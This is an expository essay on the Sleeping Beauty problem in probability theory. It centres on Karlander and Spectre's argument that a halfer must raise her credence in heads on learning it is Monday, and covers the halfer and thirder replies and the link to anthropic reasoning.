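# Karlander and Spectre's "Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday" and the Problem It Poses for Halfers

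## The Sleeping Beauty experiment and the two main answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and rational belief. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep, wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads? Most philosophers who have published an answer say 1/3, and a minority say 1/2. In *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday* (2010), Karl Karlander and Levi Spectre argued for 1/3. They began with a difficulty for the minority view. If Beauty starts from 1/2 and then learns that it is Monday, she seems forced to conclude that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will probably land heads.

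The puzzle goes back to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein published a version in 1997, in a paper on decisions under imperfect recall. The philosopher Adam Elga made it famous in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), using a name coined by Robert Stalnaker.

David Lewis described the experiment this way in his 2001 reply to Elga. On Sunday the researchers explain the whole procedure to Beauty, who believes all of it, and then put her to sleep. On Monday they wake her briefly. At first they do not tell her what day it is, but after a while they tell her that it is Monday, and Karlander and Spectre's problem depends on this step. Then they erase her memory of the waking and put her back to sleep. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Tuesday too, and because of the erasure this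 waking feels to her exactly as Monday's did. The question is about her state of mind just after she wakes, before anyone has mentioned the day.

In Elga's version of the experiment, the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep on Sunday. Elga points out that no such drug has to exist, as long as Beauty believes that the set-up is as the researchers described it.

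### Four ideas the argument needs

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. Before a fair die is rolled, for example, she has credence 1/6 in a six. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. On learning E, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E. If she learns that the die landed on an even number, her credence in a six rises to 1/3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person conditionalizes by setting her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scaling up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. This keeps the ratios among the remaining credences the same.

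Centred evidence is evidence about who one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world is like. The standard example is John Perry's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes. A shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that customer. He already knew that somebody was making a mess, but now he learns which of the people in the shop he is.

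The last of the four is the Principal Principle, which Lewis had formulated years earlier. Under this principle, a person's credence in a chance event should equal its known chance, unless she has inadmissible evidence, meaning evidence about the outcome beyond its chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have credence 1/2 in heads, but not if a reliable time traveler has told her how it lands.

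Conditionalization does not work well for centred beliefs, and this is a large part of why the puzzle is hard. Under the rule, a belief that reaches certainty stays certain. That is fine for a belief about the atomic number of lead, but not for a belief about what time it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should have given up that certainty half an hour later. Similarly, Beauty is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday, but should not be on Monday. So nobody can settle the matter just by conditionalizing her Sunday credences on whatever she learns when she wakes. Some extra premise has to link her credences before sleep to her credences after it, and Elga and Lewis choose different ones.

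### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes she knows that she is in one of three situations. The usual labels for them are:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Heads on Tuesday is missing because Beauty would be asleep. While she is awake, then, heads is true exactly when she is in H1, so her credence in heads equals her credence in H1. P denotes her credences just after waking.

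Elga first mentions a quick argument for 1/3. If the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of all wakings will follow a toss that landed heads. Beauty cannot tell her present waking from any of the others, so she should give heads a credence of 1/3. But a halfer (someone who holds that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2) can count experiments instead of wakings, and the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments. Both sides agree on these frequencies, but the quick argument gives no reason to base credence on the share of wakings rather than the share of experiments. Elga's main argument, which has two steps, avoids this problem because it does not rely on counting.

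Suppose that Beauty, just awake, learns that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2. These feel the same to her and belong to the same possible world (a complete way things could be), in which the coin lands tails and the researchers wake her twice. They differ only in where she now is in that world. Elga says that "even a highly restricted principle of indifference" requires her to divide her credence equally between them. The general principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over any possibilities one has no reason to distinguish, has long been controversial. Elga applies it only to positions within a single possible world. If she should give T1 and T2 equal credence after learning that the coin landed tails, then by conditionalization P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

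The other step concerns Monday. The researchers use a coin toss to decide whether to wake Beauty once or twice. They can toss the coin first, or they can wake her on Monday, which happens in any case, and toss it afterwards. Elga holds that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be the same either way. So suppose they toss it afterwards and Beauty knows this. If she then learns that it is Monday, she is in H1 or T1, and her credence in H1 is her credence that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Elga says this should be 1/2, even though tails would lead to a second waking the next day. By conditionalization again, her credences on waking, before she learns the day, should satisfy P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

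All three credences are now equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. Beauty's credence in heads is therefore 1/3. People who accept this answer are called thirders.

Yet on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2, and Elga does not claim that she has learned anything since then that would explain the drop. She knew that she would wake on Monday, and may even have known exactly what waking would feel like. She has not suffered any mental mishap either, since the first dose of the drug comes after the Monday waking. On Elga's account, her credence changes because she has begun to treat her own position in time as relevant to the coin. By contrast, someone who wonders on Sunday whether it is 1:01 or 1:02 has credence 1/2 in heads either way. On waking, Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 =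 1/3.

Elga's answer also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says, roughly, that anyone who is certain what her credence will rationally be tomorrow should adopt that credence today. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, but she is right to keep it at 1/2. Elga concludes that the principle is false, even in a heavily qualified form.

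### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis instead starts from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which everyone agrees is 1/2. Only new relevant evidence can change a credence. On waking, she gains the centred evidence that she is in H1, T1 or T2, but Lewis thinks this is irrelevant to how the coin lands, because she was going to be woken in the experiment either way. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, so P(H1) = 1/2. Lewis accepts Elga's restricted indifference principle, so he divides the other half equally between T1 and T2, giving each 1/4.

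| | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| H1 (heads, Monday) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T1 (tails, Monday) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| T2 (tails, Tuesday) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Credence that it is Monday | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Credence in heads after learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The two men agree on a good deal:

- Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2.
- On waking, T1 and T2 deserve equal credence.
- The toss may come after the Monday waking.
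- Beauty should conditionalize when the researchers tell her that it is Monday, and this raises her credence in heads.
- Waking rules out no possible world that she had not ruled out on Sunday.

Elga and Lewis disagree about when Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. Elga says it should be 1/2 after she is told that it is Monday, because a fair toss is still to come, and he works backwards to 1/3 on waking. Lewis says it should be 1/2 on waking, because she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday, and he works forwards to 2/3 after the announcement. Given their shared assumptions, her credence cannot be 1/2 at both times.

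The table also shows a weakness in Elga's explanation of the drop. On Lewis's numbers, too, Beauty treats the day as relevant to the coin, since her credence in heads is 2/3 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. The weighted average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, just as on Sunday. So a change in what she counts as relevant does not by itself force her credence in heads to change. The drop in Elga's argument comes entirely from the premise about the coin toss still to come.

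Both columns had appeared in print before Elga or Lewis wrote. Piccione and Rubinstein compared two rules for forming beliefs in such cases. One uses the long-run share of visits to each situation and gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. The other takes the original probability of each complete course of events and divides it equally among the points within it at which the person has to act, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. They found both reasonable and had no firm view about which was right, but they noticed that the halfer numbers can cost money. Suppose Beauty is offered, at every waking, a bet that wins her $1.10 on heads and loses her $1 on tails. With credence 1/2 in heads, she expects to gain five cents and accepts. But on tails she accepts twice, so over the whole experiment she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, an average loss of 45 cents. A halfer may object that this argument carries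 little weight as it stands, because a bet that is made twice whenever it loses is a poor measure of belief. Elga's argument does not depend on betting.

Most published positions are still thirder, according to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Halfers disagree about the last line of the table. Lewisian halfers follow Lewis in raising Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, while double halfers keep it at 1/2.

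### The dilemma

Karlander and Spectre think the case is rightly called a paradox, because each answer seems to break a rule that nobody wants to give up.

Elga's answer conflicts with what Karlander and Spectre call the No New Evidence Principle, on which one has warrant for changing a credence only if one has received new relevant evidence or information. They count evidence about one's own reasoning, such as the discovery of a mistake, so the principle is not especially strict. Beauty has made no mistake, and Elga himself holds that she has received no new information, yet on his answer she must lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Elga calls this kind of change surprising. Karlander and Spectre consider it much worse, since it would mean that it is sometimes irrational for people to proportion their beliefs to their evidence.

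This is a little harsh on Elga, who defines "new information" narrowly in a footnote, as evidence that rules out possible worlds not already ruled out. Beauty could get none of that and still get relevant evidence of another kind, most obviously centred evidence. But Elga does not claim that waking gives her such evidence, and without it the drop to 1/3 has no source that counts under the principle.

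Lewis's answer is consistent with the No New Evidence Principle but seems to conflict with the Principal Principle. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2. Her credences in H1 and T1 stay in a ratio of two to one, so her credence in heads becomes 2/3, even though she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis recognized this consequence and defended it.

Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) describes the drawbacks of the two answers in much the same way in *Credence and self-location*. Thirders have to give up or modify Conditionalization and Reflection, and halfers have to give up or modify the Principal Principle. He proposes keeping all three by giving heads a credence of 1/2 and "heads and it is Monday" (H1) a credence of 1/3. But when Beauty is awake, she is certain that the coin lands heads if and only if she is in H1, so she would have different credences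 in two claims that she knows are either both true or both false.

Karlander and Spectre answer 1/3 and try to keep both the No New Evidence Principle and the match between credence and chance. To do so, they argue that Beauty gains relevant evidence when she wakes, which they think Elga and Lewis both deny.

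## When Beauty is told that it is Monday: the problem for halfers and its bearing on anthropic reasoning

Before they argue that waking gives Beauty evidence, Karlander and Spectre give a short argument against the answer 1/2. Suppose that the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday before they toss the coin. She conditionalizes on the news, and by Bayes' theorem,

Pr(Heads | Monday) = Pr(Monday | Heads) × Pr(Heads) / Pr(Monday).

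If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so Pr(Monday | Heads) = 1 and the right-hand side reduces to Pr(Heads) / Pr(Monday). For a halfer, Pr(Heads) is 1/2. Since Beauty does not know on waking that it is Monday, Pr(Monday) is less than 1, and the result is more than 1/2. The result is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 with Lewis's numbers and (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 with Elga's.

The derivation does not depend on the indifference principle, so a halfer cannot avoid the result by dividing credence in tails unequally between Monday and Tuesday. Even if Beauty is 99 percent confident on waking that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.505 when she learns that it is.

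Karlander and Spectre state the general condition: once Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2 only if her credence in Monday on waking was exactly twice her credence in heads. This condition does not by itself require a waking credence of 1/3 in heads, because credences of 0.4 in heads and 0.8 in Monday also satisfy it. Getting 1/3 also requires the assumption that the two tails wakings deserve equal credence. But if Beauty's waking credence in heads is 1/2, as halfers hold, she meets the condition only if she is already certain that it is Monday.

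Little of this was new in 2010. The condition is equivalent to Elga's claim that H1 and T1 deserve equal credence, and Lewis had already conceded the 2/3. But the derivation does show that the problem comes from combining the 1/2 with three other assumptions: that Beauty is unsure of the day, that she conditionalizes on the news that it is Monday, and that her credence about a toss still to come should equal its chance. Halfers have tried dropping each of these three.

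| Position | Monday, on waking | Heads, on waking | Heads, after the news | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Sunday's credence in heads |
| Lewisian halfer | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | The match with the chance of a future toss |
| Double halfer | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Ordinary conditionalization |
| Steadfast halfer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Doubt about the day |

### Lewis accepts 2/3

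Lewis relied on the Principal Principle's exception for inadmissible evidence. He imagined a prophet whose record is so good that one has to suspect him of getting news from the future. If the prophet recommended a credence different from the known chance, Lewis would follow him. He thought Beauty is in a similar position when she learns that it is Monday, because she gets centred evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it", and her credence may therefore depart from the chance.

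This reply probably gives Lewis's conclusion no independent support. He calls the news that it is Monday relevant because it raises Beauty's credence in heads by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. But on Elga's numbers it also raises her credence by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2, so both sides agree that the news is relevant. They disagree about whether her credence may then differ from the chance of heads, and Lewis gets that result only by starting from 1/2. We can check a prophet's record without first deciding what to believe about the coin, but nothing comparable supports treating "it is Monday" as a kind of prophecy. The reply shows that Lewis's position is consistent, but it gives no reason to accept that position to someone who doubts the initial credence of 1/2.

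Bostrom (2007) makes a related objection in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*. Lewis and Elga agree that the time of the toss makes no difference, so suppose the researchers toss the coin just before Beauty wakes on Monday. On waking, she learns that she is now in the period after the toss. If learning that one is not in the future can bear on the coin, it is hard to see why learning that one is in the future cannot, and Lewis gives no reason. Bostrom does not think this helps thirders much. In his view, intuitions about which evidence is admissible are no firmer than intuitions about the answer itself, so the Principal Principle cannot settle the dispute for either side.

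A credence of 2/3 in heads also exposes Beauty to a sure loss, in a pair of bets devised by Kai Draper and Joel Pust. In Hawley's version (2010, *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*), a bookie sells her a ticket on Sunday for $15 that pays $30 on tails. On Monday, after both have learned the day, he sells her a ticket that pays $30 on heads for $20, which her credence of 2/3 makes a fair price. She has then spent $35 and will collect $30 however the coin lands. Each bet happens once, so a Lewisian halfer cannot object that the number of bets depends on the outcome, as one can to Piccione and Rubinstein's example. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that Beauty can foresee this change of credence on Sunday. Thirders who violate the Reflection Principle can plead that Beauty has lost track of the day, but Lewisian halfers cannot, because she knows it is Monday when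 her credence is 2/3.

### Double halfers change the rule

To keep heads at 1/2 both times, double halfers need a different way of responding to centred evidence. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, proposes one that he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. It begins from hypothetical priors, the credences a person ought to have with no evidence at all, and has three steps:

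1. Set to zero every position (a person and time within a possible world) that the evidence rules out.
2. Take the worlds that still contain at least one open position and scale their credences to sum to 1, keeping the ratios of their priors.
3. Within each world, divide its credence among the open positions in proportion to their priors.

When Beauty wakes, the heads world and the tails world are both still possible, so each keeps a credence of 1/2. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, but the tails world remains possible because T1 does. All of the 1/4 she had given to T2 therefore goes to T1. Ordinary conditionalization would have given two thirds of that 1/4 to H1, which is how Lewis gets a credence of 2/3 in heads.

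Meacham has a reason for the rule that does not depend on Sleeping Beauty. Someone who watches a clock change from 9:00 to 9:01 replaces every position she thought she might occupy with a later one. If she updates position by position, she needs a further principle to keep her beliefs about ordinary facts stable as time passes. Settling her credences in whole worlds first provides most of that stability without the extra principle.

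The rule has odd results when Beauty's experiences vary, as Meacham points out. Suppose that on tails she wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday, while on heads a second toss decides the colour of Monday's room. If she wakes and sees black, she can rule out half of the heads worlds but none of the tails worlds, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. It would fall by the same amount if she saw white. Meacham replies that such results arise only for people in outlandish situations.

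Conitzer gives a simpler example that he thinks refutes the rule. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. They show her one coin on the first day and the other on the second, but she cannot tell which coin she is looking at. On Sunday her credence that the coins match is 1/2. If she sees heads, three of the four outcomes remain, and the coins match in only one of them, so under the rule her credence in a match drops to 1/3. The same happens if she sees tails. When the researchers then tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day it is. She knows in advance that it will, even though she does not sleep or forget anything between seeing the coin and learning the day.

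Michael Titelbaum's 2012 objection challenges the reason for being a double halfer. He adds a second coin toss on Tuesday, which has no effect on the experiment, and asks how confident Beauty should be on waking that today's coin will land heads. Today's coin lands heads if it is Monday and Monday's toss lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss lands heads. A halfer gives the first possibility 1/2. If her credence in Tuesday is 1/4, she gives the second 1/8, for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Titelbaum imagines the experimenters handing Beauty the coin and telling her that it is fair and that she may flip it herself. Double halfers rejected Lewis's view to avoid being more than half confident that a future fair toss will land heads, but here they are that confident even before Beauty is told what day it is.

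Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), accepts the arithmetic but denies that double halfers have a special problem. He considers direct inference, the practice of setting a credence equal to a known chance. Beauty knows that today's toss is a fair one, which supports 1/2. She also knows three chances about the experiment as a whole:

- The chance is 1/2 that she is awake for only one toss and that it lands heads.
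- The chance is 1/4 that she is awake for two tosses and exactly one lands heads.
- The chance is 1/4 that no toss on a waking day lands heads.

Her credence that today's toss lands heads is 1 in the first case, 1/2 in the second and 0 in the third, which gives 5/8 again. When two direct inferences conflict, the usual advice is to prefer the one that uses the more specific description. Pust argues that neither description is more specific here, since one inference concerns a toss within an experiment and the other concerns the experiment. So the inferences undermine each other, and direct inference doesn't determine her credence. A double halfer who answers 5/8 has therefore broken no accepted rule.

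Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that a conflict between two inferences shows only that at least one is faulty. The second inference starts from credence 1/2 that there is only one waking-day toss and it lands heads. That happens exactly when Monday's coin lands heads, so the premise is the halfer's own answer. Thirders can explain why they reject it. On waking, Beauty knows that either Monday's coin lands tails or it is Monday. Tails entails this claim, so if she could have doubted the claim beforehand, learning it must raise her credence in tails. By that argument, her evidence is inadmissible for Monday's toss, while nothing seems to make it inadmissible for today's. A double halfer has to say the reverse, and Ackermans finds no argument for that.

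Ackermans seems right that one of Pust's two inferences could fail without the other. But the argument about Monday's toss requires a state in which Beauty does not yet know that she has been woken, and double halfers such as Pust deny that she can conditionalize from such a state. Ackermans concedes that his defence may not be conclusive. The exchange leaves double halfers without an explanation for their 5/8, but it does not show that their position is inconsistent.

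### Steadfast halfers remove the doubt about the day

Titelbaum's objection does not apply to a halfer who is certain that it is Monday, because today's toss is then Monday's toss. Patrick Hawley defends this certainty, calling it "optimism". Ackermans follows Schwarz in calling the position steadfast halfing. Schwarz himself defends Lewis's answer on grounds of expected accuracy.

Hawley accepts Karlander and Spectre's arithmetic, along with Lewis's reason for a credence of 1/2 in heads on waking and Elga's reason for 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday. The two credences can be equal only if Pr(Monday) = 1, so he concludes that Beauty should be certain on waking that it is Monday. On his view, Elga's mistake was the indifference principle. Beauty should stay certain that it is Monday even if she learns that the coin landed tails.

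Karlander and Spectre assume that Beauty does not know what day it is. Hawley would answer that a story can stipulate that she is unsure, but not that she ought to be. He also partly defends being certain that it is Monday. The drug makes her beliefs on Tuesday the same as her beliefs on Monday, so she cannot be right about the day both times. If she always believes that it is Monday, she is right on Monday and wrong only on Tuesday, when she may not be woken. Hawley notes that full certainty is the best compromise if error is measured linearly, but not if it is measured by the Brier score, which squares the errors.

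The position looks weaker when Beauty has to bet. Suppose that at each waking she can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $40 if it is Monday. She is certain that today's ticket would earn her $10, but she also expects that, if the coin lands tails, she will buy another tomorrow and lose $30. Hawley calculates the value of buying as 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × ($10 − $30) = −$5, so Beauty declines. This saves her from a sure loss, but she turns down a bet she is certain to win today because she thinks it as likely as not that she will make the same judgment tomorrow, on the same grounds, and be wrong. It is hard to see how those grounds justify certainty now.

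### A million extra wakings

The size of the Monday effect depends on the number of wakings, and Bostrom uses this to test both of the original answers. In his version, the researchers still wake Beauty once if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails they wake her on Monday and on a million further days, erasing her memory each time.

If Beauty is a thirder, she gives each of the 1,000,002 possible wakings equal credence. Her credence in heads is therefore about 0.000001 when she wakes, and it rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is the first day. If she is a Lewisian halfer, her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes. She spreads the other half over the 1,000,001 tails wakings, so the first day gets almost none of it, and learning that it is the first day raises her credence in heads to about 0.999999. If she is a double halfer, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 throughout.

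Bostrom thinks the Lewisian result would be ruinous. Suppose the researchers toss the coin ten times and wake Beauty on a million days unless all ten tosses land heads, an outcome with a chance below one in a thousand. On the first day, they tell her what day it is and then offer her a single bet that pays $1,000 if all ten land heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise. By Lewis's reasoning, she should be more than 99 percent confident of ten heads and accept the bet, which Bostrom calls crazy.

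These two patterns also appear in anthropic reasoning, which asks what people can infer from their existence and their place among all observers. Karlander and Spectre do not discuss anthropic arguments in their paper. Other writers, including Bostrom, make the connection.

The Lewisian pattern matches the Doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that someone gives equal credence to the hypotheses that 200 billion and that 200 trillion humans will ever live. The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that one should reason as if one were a random member of the class of all observers like oneself. Under that assumption, a birth rank of about 100 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. The credence in the smaller total therefore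 rises from 1/2 to about 0.999, so humanity probably has a short future. Learning one's birth rank corresponds to learning that it is the first day, and early extinction corresponds to heads.

The thirder pattern matches the self-indication assumption, which philosophers introduced to block the Doomsday argument. On this assumption, one's existence is evidence for a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the example, one's existence favours the larger total by a thousand to one, and one's low birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same ratio, so the two effects cancel. Beauty's credence in heads likewise starts near zero and returns to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

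Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two, which are equally plausible on other grounds. According to one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and according to the other, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks thirders reason the same way. If the universe might be infinite and contain infinitely many people in exactly one's own state of mind, then by their reasoning they should be certain that it is infinite, and no measurement could change that.

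A thirder can question the step from wakings to observers. Bostrom makes it with a variant in which, on tails, the researchers create a duplicate of Beauty on Tuesday instead of waking her again, and he then applies Elga's indifference principle across different people. He notes that Kierland and Monton treat duplicated people differently from repeated wakings of one person. For anyone who became a thirder because of the Monday argument, it also matters that Beauty's credence of 1/2 after the news rests on the known chance of a future toss, while cosmological theories have only the credence one gave them beforehand. Bostrom replies that only the prior credence matters, and that the millionfold wakings could just as well depend on a distant digit of pi. But that reply sets aside the premise about chance on which Elga's argument depended.

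Meacham raises two similar objections without appealing to cosmology. Someone who reasons like Elga, and gives even a tiny credence to the idea that scientists keep making brains in vats with experiences just like hers, will in time become convinced of it. Someone who reasons like Lewis has the opposite problem. If an enemy who has always carried out her threats announces that she will create a huge number of such brains at midnight and destroy them an hour later, the Lewisian will be almost sure by morning that the enemy did not create them.

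Bostrom's hybrid model is meant to avoid both the presumptuous philosopher and the ruinous bet. On waking, Beauty has Lewis's credences of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings, so extra wakings do not count in favour of tails. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads stays at 1/2, so being early does not count in favour of heads. Bostrom argues that this does not violate conditionalization. He treats the Beauty who knows the day and the Beauty who does not as different parts of one agent. Before she learns the day, Beauty gives zero credence to being the part that knows it, so she has no conditional credence for the later part to adopt.

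The trouble is that any new evidence turns one such part into another. Bostrom answers that this change is irrelevant in ordinary cases, but he identifies the exceptions mainly by the bad results that would otherwise follow. His model also makes Beauty's credence depend on what happens in other experiments. If the researchers repeat the procedure in a second week, and she cannot tell which week it is, her credence that the present week's coin lands heads is 5/12. With thousands of repetitions, her credence approaches 1/3.

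## Two coins and a bell: Karlander and Spectre's argument for one third

Karlander and Spectre introduce a version of the experiment with two fair coins to show that Beauty learns something relevant when she wakes. The researchers toss both coins. The number coin determines whether they wake her once (heads) or twice (tails). If they wake her only once, the day coin determines whether they do so on Monday (heads) or Tuesday (tails).

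| Day coin | Number coin | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Awake | Asleep |
| Heads | Tails | Awake | Awake |
| Tails | Heads | Asleep | Awake |
| Tails | Tails | Awake | Awake |

On Sunday Beauty gives each row a credence of 1/4, so her credence that she will wake only once is 1/2. Suppose she then wakes and the researchers tell her that it is Monday. She can rule out tails on the day coin with heads on the number coin, because she would have slept through Monday. Three equally likely rows remain, and she wakes just once in only one of them, so her credence in a single waking falls to 1/3. (In a footnote to the archived manuscript, Karlander and Spectre write that she could rule out heads on both coins. This looks like a slip, since in their own table she is awake on Monday in that case.)

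They imagine a sceptic who tells Beauty that she has learned nothing, since she always knew she would wake. She can reply that nobody could have known in advance that she would wake today, because that depended on the coins. If the sceptic then tells her only the day, she can name a pair of outcomes that did not occur.

A Lewisian halfer can resist even here. By Lewis's reasoning, waking leaves each row at 1/4, and Beauty splits the credence of each double-waking row between its two days. When she learns that it is Monday, she is left with 1/4 for the single waking and 1/8 for each double-waking row, so her credence in a single waking is still 1/2. But if the researchers had told her on Sunday only that Monday would be a waking day, her credence would have dropped to 1/3. It is hard to see why learning the same fact by waking on Monday should leave it at 1/2. Button, Rothschild and Spectre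 later gave a separate argument against halfers, based on the same case, in *Too clever by halving* (2024).

### From two coins back to one

In the original experiment, Beauty knows on Sunday that Monday will be a waking day, so it is less clear what she could learn by waking on it. Karlander and Spectre answer that she gains "potentially new" information by learning of the present day that it is a waking day. Philosophers call such knowledge de re because it concerns a particular thing, whether or not one knows the thing's usual name. What she has learned depended on the coin if the present day is Tuesday, but not if it is Monday. She has information about the present day and about the calendar, but she cannot tell how the two connect. Karlander and Spectre propose that she weigh each possible connection by its probability, which they regard as a general principle rather than a special rule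 for this puzzle.

Karlander and Spectre also describe the change as a loss of knowledge. On Sunday, Beauty knew that she did not know Tuesday to be a waking day. Once awake, she can no longer be sure of this, because she knows that today is a waking day and today may be Tuesday. Losing knowledge often gives people no reason to change their other credences. They think this loss is different because Beauty knows what she has lost track of and can work out how likely each possibility is.

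Karlander and Spectre acknowledge a debt to Weintraub's *Sleeping Beauty* (2004), which defended 1/3 by arguing that Beauty does receive new information, namely that she is awake now. In Weintraub's supporting example, the researchers show Beauty three flashes of light and erase her memory after each. One flash is red and two are green if the coin lands heads, and two are red and one is green if it lands tails. Beauty knows beforehand that she will see red at some point, but when she sees a red flash her credence in heads should still drop to 1/3. Karlander and Spectre note that their two-coin case resembles this one. They replace "I am awake now" with "this day is a waking day", partly because Beauty is already certain on Sunday that she is awake.

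But the step from two coins to one leaves a gap. In the two-coin case, Beauty gets news about the coins whichever day it is. In the original case she gets it only if it is Tuesday, yet Karlander and Spectre want her to change her credence on Monday too. If "this day" simply refers to Monday, she learns that she is awake on Monday, and on Sunday she was already certain that she would be. The No New Evidence Principle requires her to have received evidence, and it is not obvious that possibly having received it is enough. So their argument requires that Beauty can refer to the day and still doubt that it is a waking day.

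### The calculation

When Beauty wakes, she uses the words "this day" to introduce a name, d, for whatever day it is. Let Wd be the claim that d is a waking day. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(Tails | Wd) = Pr(Tails) × Pr(Wd | Tails) / Pr(Wd).

She does not know which day d is, so she gets Pr(Wd) by averaging over the two possibilities:

Pr(Wd) = Pr(d = Monday) × Pr(Wd | d = Monday) + Pr(d = Tuesday) × Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday).

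Karlander and Spectre fill in the numbers as follows:

- Pr(Tails) is 1/2, because the coin is fair.
- Pr(Wd | Tails) is 1, because on tails she wakes on both days.
- Pr(Wd | d = Monday) is 1, because she wakes on Monday in any case.
- Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday) is 1/2, because she wakes on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails.
- Pr(d = Monday) and Pr(d = Tuesday) are each 1/2, because nothing favours either day until she takes account of being awake.

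The result is

Pr(Tails | Wd) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3,

which leaves 1/3 for heads. The calculation works just as well if the researchers tossed the coin on Sunday, so it does not need Elga's premise about a toss still to come.

Horgan had already reached 1/3 in much the same way in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (2007). His Beauty sets aside the information that the experimenters have woken her today and gives a credence of 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. She then restores this information, which rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday and raises her credence in each of the other three to 1/3. Karlander and Spectre's numbers also imply a credence of 1/4 for each of the four original combinations.

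### When Beauty could hold the prior

The calculation starts from a credence of 3/4 that this day is a waking day. Beauty seems never to have that credence in the original experiment, because she isn't thinking about the question while asleep and already knows the answer when awake.

Karlander and Spectre respond with a case they call BELL, which John Hawthorne brought to their attention. Beauty is awake on both days, and the researchers erase her memory on Monday night so she cannot tell which day it is. A bell rings at six in the evening on Monday however the coin lands, and at six on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Before six, Beauty can give the current day a name and ask how likely the bell is to ring on that day. Her credence should be 3/4. If she hears the bell, she conditionalizes, and her credence in tails rises to 2/3. The prior in this case is an ordinary credence that she holds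 for most of the day. Karlander and Spectre think the original case differs only in that people have to be awake to reason, which is a fact about human bodies. If Beauty could think clearly while asleep, waking up would affect her credences just as the bell does.

In their other case, COGNIZER, the reasoner is an observer outside the experiment. He knows that the researchers are running the original experiment on a woman, but not whether they first put her to sleep on Saturday night or Sunday night. On Monday morning he hears that she is awake as part of the experiment. If it began on Sunday night, this is her first day and she would be awake in any case. If it began on Saturday night, this is her second day and she is awake only because the coin landed tails. With equal credence in the two starting times, he too arrives at 2/3 for tails. He has lost no memories and knows what day of the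 week it is. Even before he heard anything about the woman, he could refer to the current day, so his ability to pick it out is easy to separate from his discovery that it is a waking day. Beauty gains both at once, and Karlander and Spectre think this is why people confuse them.

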